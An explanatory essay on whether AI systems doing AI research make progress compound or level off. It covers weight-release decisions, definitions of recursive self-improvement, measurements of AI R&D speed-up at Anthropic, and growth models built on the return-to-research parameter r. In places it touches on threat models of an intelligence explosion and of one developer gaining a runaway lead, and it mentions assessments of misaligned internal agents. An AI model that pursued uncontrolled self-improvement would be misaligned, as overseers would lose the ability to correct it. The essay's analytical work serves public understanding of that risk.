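# Whether frontier AI gains reinforce themselves or level off, and what that means for releasing models

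## What is the disagreement about?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest ones, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. These companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest new ones, so each generation of models helps build the next. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Economists, AI researchers and investors disagree about whether these gains will reinforce themselves or level off.

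One view is that the gains compound. An AI system that can do research helps build a better system, which can then do more research, faster, on the same chips. The fullest statement of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Years of progress might then fit into months. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, but they also suggest considering the reverse case, in which progress would probably slow a great deal with only a tenth of today's researchers.

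Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in an August 2026 essay quoted in Latent Space's *Muse Glimmer and Spark*. In theory, he wrote, a self-improving system could get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing, so a developer with a fraction of the world's chips could surpass all the others combined.

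On the other view, the gains level off and the field stays crowded. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ideas also spread. Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equal frontier models in early 2026, overtaking one another every few weeks, and knew of no mechanism that could give one of them a lead the others could never match. Microsoft's Windows had such a mechanism, because its users attracted developers, whose software attracted more users. Buyers who can't tell two models apart choose on price, so sellers undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect this to happen to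 companies that sell bare access to models. They think AI will create enormous value, and that developers will keep a share of it mainly by selling products that customers find hard to leave. They consider a runaway lead through self-improvement highly implausible.

The two views lead to different decisions about whether to publish each new model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If gains compound, the model can do the research needed to build its successor. Publishing the weights would immediately give every rival the same research capacity, so the developer does better to keep the model in-house and put it to that use. If gains level off, rivals will have something as good within months, and secrecy only lets the developer charge higher prices until then. A company that earns its money elsewhere may then prefer to give the weights away. Meta sells advertising, so a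 free model costs it little and, as NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out, undercuts rivals that charge for access.

Companies' beliefs about AI progress only loosely match their release policies, though. A company that earns its money from access fees has reason to keep its weights private whether it expects gains to reinforce themselves or level off. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026 but published the weights of a version of it later that year, as The Indian Express reports in *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

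### Training, weights and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it assigns these probabilities. In the initial stage of training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A training run for a frontier model can take three months or more.

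The developer then refines the model for particular kinds of work in post-training, for instance by having it attempt mathematics or coding problems, checking the answers automatically, and adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains come increasingly from this stage, including from techniques that let a model use more computing power while producing an answer.

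Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a small model by frontier standards, has 30 billion weights. They take up about 60 gigabytes in full and about 18 in a compressed version that runs on a single gaming graphics card. Anyone who has the file can run the model, train it further or alter it.

Developers use computing power, or compute, for three things. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a released model. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, often in runs whose weights never reach a product. Inference compute goes into running a model that already exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%. Inference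 used to be mostly for serving customers, but developers now also use it to do research, which is how a model contributes to its successor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

Better training methods can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a developer can reach last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues find that the training compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Two estimates that cover the whole development process, including post-training, put the gain at 3.5 and 10 times a year, a difference large enough to change the conclusions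 people draw. Tripling efficiency has roughly the same effect as tripling the chips available for training, provided the new methods work equally well at every scale. Efficiency gains also feed back into AI research sooner than hardware gains do. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can use a better model for research almost at once, while better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

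### From internal use to downloadable weights

A developer can keep a model to itself, give it to everyone, or choose something in between, and Latent Space's news roundup for 8–10 August 2026 includes examples of most of these options. Anthropic announced a mathematical result from a Claude model it had not released. Using a model inside the company, before or without releasing it, is called internal deployment. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved security specialists only. Claude Sonnet 5 is open to any paying customer, and Anthropic made its price permanent at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Those customers send text to a service and get text back, but never hold the model's weights. Meta put the weights of its Muse Glimmer model online.

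Of these models, only Muse Glimmer is open-weight, and the others are closed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one that anybody can download and modify. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code so that others can replicate the work. Few developers do this. None of the sixteen notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

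A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can patch, monitor or switch off a model that it hosts, but it cannot control copies that others have downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason not to publish weights, whether AI gains reinforce themselves or level off.

### What "self-improvement" means

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described self-reinforcing AI gains in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is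 an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The weak point in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine may be able to design a better one without the total improvement becoming large. Suppose the first machine improves on itself by 10 points, its successor by 5, the next by 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some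 input that the machines cannot supply slows the process.

Later writers called the process recursive self-improvement but disagreed about what the term covers. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is nearly as broad. It counts AI that writes better code and designs for its successors, AI that produces better training data, and groups of AI systems that gain from dividing up work. For Anthropic, the term means a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says does not exist yet. The Associated Press found the same split among the leading developers in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. One person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement began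 years ago and another that it has not begun, and both can be right. It causes less trouble to use the term in the broad sense, where AI systems help to build better AI systems that then help to build still better ones, and to give anything stronger its own name.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four senses in which AI gains could reinforce themselves. The weakest is a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow. Nearly every technology has one. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in degree because, as it replaces people in more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next.

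Under the second definition, research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ human researchers, because new methods spread slowly or because regulators require it. Automatable research also might not accelerate, if each new discovery is sufficiently harder than the last.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. For example, efficiency might double in 12 months, then again in 6, then in 4, then in 3, all with the same staff and chips. Doubling at a steady rate does not qualify. Full automation isn't strictly necessary, because acceleration depends on the strength of the feedback loop, for which Cunningham and colleagues derive a mathematical condition. By their rough calculation, the loop is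 still too weak, though it appears to be strengthening.

An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, means that capability goes to infinity by a finite date. This would happen if doubling times were 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, because infinitely many such doublings fit into two years. It would not happen with the earlier series (12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on). Those doublings also get faster without end, but their total length grows past any limit, so capability becomes enormous without becoming infinite on any particular day. Ord shows that a family of growth paths behaves this way, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since something would stop the real process first. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean years of advances arriving in months or less, so denying an explosion in the strict sense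 doesn't contradict them. An acceleration driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

### Speed, lag and profit

Even when the terms are clear, people tend to switch between three questions: how fast the frontier advances, how far behind the followers are, and who earns the profits.

Frontier AI can advance quickly while other models stay close behind, as they do now. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's analysis finds that this length has been doubling about every five and a half months for closed models, and that open models reach the same level about 4.4 months later. In hacking and cyber defence, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, according to Hedlin. These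 comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer using a better model internally is further ahead than they show.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. At the present pace, a follower 4.4 months behind handles tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, the follower's tasks would be about a twentieth as long. Ord's claim about a widening gap requires only that progress speed up while the lag stays the same. It is harder to say whether the lag itself would grow or shrink, because followers can use AI in their research too. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky already disagreed about this when they debated the subject in 2008. The faster the frontier moves, the more ability a developer gives away by releasing its weights. Giving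 rivals 4.4 months of progress means giving them less than one doubling today, but more than four if the doubling time is one month.

Profit does not always follow either of these. The near-equal models Evans describes from early 2026 had very unequal audiences. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, a lead that differences in capability did not explain. That lead was in users rather than profit, since only about 5% of them paid. Some customers also still pay more for the best models when others are only a short time behind. NDTV's commentary puts open models about four months behind, at roughly a third of the cost per unit of capability, yet enterprise use of them has reportedly fallen because large companies pay extra for support, managed services and top performance.

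Rapid progress also doesn't guarantee a return to the companies that pay for it. Narayanan and Kapur draw a comparison with the late 1990s, when telecom companies expanded the capacity of their networks 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and investors lost about $2 trillion in market value. The theory behind this comparison applies only if rival products stay similar, which they can do even while all of them are improving quickly.

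## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

The pace of frontier AI progress depends partly on how much of the research AI systems can take over from people. At the leading developers, AI systems already write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people choose most of the questions and decide which results to trust. Most of the figures come from the developers, and several measure how much work AI systems do, which is a poor guide to how much faster the research is going.

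### What the developers report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from only a few percent before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. Merging adds new code to the shared version that everyone uses, so this figure leaves out throwaway scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when those are included. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the amount had stayed flat for four years.

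A figure that Anthropic published in September 2026 measures research more directly. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The Associated Press explained in the Los Angeles Times that this means Claude completes most of a task, end to end, from a high-level prompt, while people still supervise it. For example, if a researcher asks for a comparison of two training methods and gets back code, results and a write-up that need some repair, that could count towards the 26%, even though a person thought of the comparison and fixed the write-up.

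OpenAI and Google have made broader statements, quoted by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically every part of the company, with coding agents helping to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither statement specifies how much of the work AI does. In September 2026 OpenAI also announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models was built by the one before it, but that people were still involved.

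### Code, speed and progress

The amount of code can rise faster than the amount of research, because an AI system may write longer code than a person would for the same job, and some of that code may serve experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

It may still be possible to infer how much more researchers get done from the increase in code. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if today's code is as useful per line as the old code, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. To illustrate Kwa's reasoning, suppose that coding used to be half of a researcher's work, and that more code can partly make up for less of everything else. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a common model of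 this kind, output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding was a third of the work, output doubles, because the cube root of 8 is 2.

The result depends heavily on how much value each line of code is assumed to have. A commenter on Kwa's post considered the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double both output and code, so code could not rise eightfold. Either the other work took much less time than that, or much of the new code is padding or goes into less valuable work. Another commenter described a similar experience, in which a team could test product ideas in code more easily than before but found good ones about as often.

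Surveys have a different problem, because researchers may not know how much faster AI makes them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

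The estimates have also risen fast. Kawasaki's *AI Used in 60% of Work, Productivity Up 50%* reports that Anthropic's engineers put their productivity gain at 50% in August 2025. By October 2026, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 12-fold figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

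AI can also speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No manager would have given someone four years for it, so Anthropic gained useful fixes it would otherwise have gone without, but didn't save four years of paid work. According to Kawasaki's summary of the August 2025 survey, 27% of the tasks that Claude helped with would likewise not have been done without it. In a broader survey of AI use by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier research on how people misjudge such effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

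Even if Anthropic's researchers do work four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by less, because it also depends on experimental compute and on training runs that take months. How much less is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, which it finds hard to believe. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect measurement of how fast staff work would leave the pace of progress largely uncertain.

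### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to time people on similar tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. According to IBM's *Does AI Really Make Coding Faster?*, each programmer supplied a list of real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

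The slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, because the models tested are now several generations old. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times is still relevant. They misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect, on work they knew well and had just finished. This is the main reason to be careful with the staff surveys, though people may not overestimate by the same amount now.

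METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but AI had become useful enough to distort the results. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial mainly measured tasks where it helps less. METR concluded in February 2026 that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It called the data an unreliable signal and said it would change the trial's design (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026, reposted by Conffab).

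Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with AI researchers. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise. A company would have to ask some of its most expensive employees to work without their main tool while it competes with rivals. Until a company agrees, the closest substitutes are tests of what AI can do alone, which don't measure how much it helps someone who is already good at the work.

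### Can AI systems do research on their own?

AI systems can do narrow research tasks that have a clear score, often better than people. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Real training runs speed up far less, because the starting code in the test leaves a lot of room for improvement. The comparisons between models and with people are therefore more informative than the size of the speedup.

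Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

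Writing a whole paper is harder. An agent has to turn a broad question into specific ones, notice when a result comes from its own mistake, decide when it has enough evidence, and explain why the work matters. A mistake at any of these stages can ruin the paper. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time and nobody corrects it, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Still, Chan and colleagues describe an early case in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards are usually lower than for the main conference.

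Research also takes judgement about what to try next, often called taste. Anthropic tested this in its own models, and the results depended heavily on which human decisions the models were compared with. The company took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude is therefore useful for catching a researcher's wrong turns, but it would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

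This fits the division of labour the developers describe. AI systems do best when someone has set the goal and can measure progress towards it, as is the case in much of AI research. But they still fail at some well-defined work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

### How much faster is AI development going?

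Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and about 15 interviews with key staff. This let them look at the pace of the models' improvement directly instead of inferring it from code or surveys. METR's central estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

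The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and less from AI working alone.

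Anthropic's estimate had seemed lower. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because METR compared the current pace with the past pace, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would expect without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), still less than double. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR nevertheless judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

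A doubling is far smaller than the 12-fold gain staff reported, but larger than many people expected. By Chan and colleagues' reading of the evidence, it is still less than self-sustaining acceleration would need. The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and that gains on the index sometimes understate gains in practical use.

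Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

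Released models also give a misleading picture of the pace. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not yet released when METR published its findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. That reading no longer holds once the internal models are included. Anthropic had previously estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, in a figure published with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it had data from newer, unreleased models.

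METR's autumn study covered only Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but that report assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, not the pace of research. Developers that track research automation mostly choose what to publish, and current laws either don't cover internal research or don't specify which figures to report. It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic's doubling is typical of frontier developers.

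Even with full access, measurement is getting harder. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models score so near the top that further improvement no longer shows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with the public models that METR tests from outside.

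## When would self-improvement keep accelerating by itself?

The doubling that METR found in Anthropic's rate of progress could be a one-time increase to a new, steady pace, or the start of an acceleration in which each gain speeds up the next. Which of these happens depends on whether better models add to the research effort faster than research gets harder. Economists have an equation that compares the two, and much of the disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about which numbers to use in it.

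### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, as do most people who model self-improvement. Apart from a constant that sets the units, it is:

rate of improvement = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which for now means the number of human researchers.

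The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. In practice, some researchers pursue the same idea and others wait for a colleague's result, so modellers usually set λ below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per year, on the left and R^λ ÷ A^β on the right. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, each time efficiency doubles. If one doubling took six months, the next would take about eight and a half.

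A developer can keep the pace steady by hiring. The number of people it needs depends on the ratio λ/β, known as r or the returns to research effort, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 2, doubling all the research ever done on a problem doubles efficiency twice. At r = 0.5, it improves efficiency by half a doubling, or about 40%.

A high r alone does not make progress accelerate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) cite estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though these may be too high. Chips still improved at a fairly steady rate because people designed them, and better chips did not increase the number of designers.

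### Closing the loop

If AI does all of the research, a developer that halves the computing power its models need can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues point out that this is straightforward only when software gains let models run on less computing power. If the gains go into training, the developer gets smarter models instead of more of them, and it is debatable whether research effort rises in the same proportion.

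With A in place of R, the growth rate is proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, which is A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates with no extra people or chips. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The threshold is λ = β, or r = 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a hypothetical AI system that writes one paper a month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the same chips can run two systems after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, with only twice as many systems to write them. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little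 over 1, and however many there are, they never take more than eight months in total.

While r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, the difference between λ and β determines by how much. Take β = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months. With r = 0.7, λ is 0.35, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^(0.35−0.5), or about 0.90. With r = 1.4, λ is 0.7, and the pace is multiplied by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Neither is far from 1, but the effect compounds. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, with these results:

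| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after ten doublings | 0.35 times the original | unchanged | 4 times the original |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 15 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Time for all ten | 8.3 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

A loop below the threshold can still achieve a lot before it slows. Eth and Davidson consider r = 0.7 with a first doubling of only one month, which they think possible once AI has taken over the research. They leave out duplicated effort, in effect setting λ to 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% in the table. Even so, software would become about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

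Above the threshold, the equation eventually gives absurd results. If the r = 1.4 case continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years, because the equation has every improvement feed back into research immediately. Ord shows that capability can go to infinity by a finite date only if the generation time, the time taken to go round the loop once, rapidly approaches zero. If each new model still takes weeks to train and test, progress may be faster than exponential, but it will not become infinite.

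### How large is r?

Nobody can measure r for fully automated AI research yet, because no company has automated its research fully. Researchers estimate r from past data, assuming that AI systems will face the same returns as people did. When efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2.

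Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published through Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI, using the number of people publishing papers in each as a stand-in for research effort. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest central value, 1.89, and the only 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

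Counting authors is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models have borrowed ideas from other fields, and if those fields grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong. A more serious problem is that compute grew quickly throughout the period, and some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from more compute, and Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when compute stops growing. But r could also be higher than estimated. For example, most estimates omit post-training, and a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

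Eth and Davidson started from earlier Epoch estimates of r for several kinds of software, with central values of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They added a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, whose efficiency typically improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%. They then adjusted upward, perhaps by as much as a factor of two for post-training and similar improvements, and by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which fell to about 0.5 to 2 when they held the stock of chips fixed, as a software intelligence explosion requires.

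Davidson and Thomas Houlden later set out such adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces smarter models. They raise it to 4 for post-training, then cut it to 3, because experimental compute would stop growing, and to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get larger scales of hardware, each with new easy discoveries to make. They then subtract 0.5, since some of the remaining discoveries will have been made by 2030. The result is a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

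Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold, and several are informed guesses. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, but that number mostly reflects the width of their range. They spread probability evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1.

Their model also lets r fall as software approaches the best that is physically possible. They put this ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first system that can do all AI research. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress then slows. Even before that, progress accelerates only slightly. With their median values, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. Most of the extra speed comes from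 AI taking over the research, which they guess would make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Based on these estimates, they see about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

Chan and colleagues get a steeper acceleration from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

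Much of that speed comes from the value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated effort would make the pace less than double. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, each doubling of efficiency takes about 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. It also requires about 20 doublings, a millionfold gain in efficiency, so r would have to hold up over a far larger gain. Chan and colleagues do say their result depends on r staying at its present level and on no other bottleneck appearing. Their result is cautious in one respect, because they start from the current pace and leave out any sudden jump when AI takes over the research.

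### When AI does only part of the research

These estimates of r describe what would happen after AI has taken over all AI research. To find out whether the loop is strong enough now, Cunningham and colleagues break it into three links. Research makes software more efficient, more efficient software yields more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these links multiply to more than 1:

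(return to research) × (capability gained from efficiency) × (research effort gained from capability) > 1

This condition follows from the Jones equation. Suppose that when efficiency rises by 1%, the last two links together raise research effort by m%. The rate of improvement then rises by (1−β) + λm percent. For progress to accelerate, the rate of improvement has to grow faster than efficiency itself, so this sum must exceed 1, or equivalently, (λ/β) × m must exceed 1. The ratio λ/β is r, the return to research. If AI does all the research and research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, m is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

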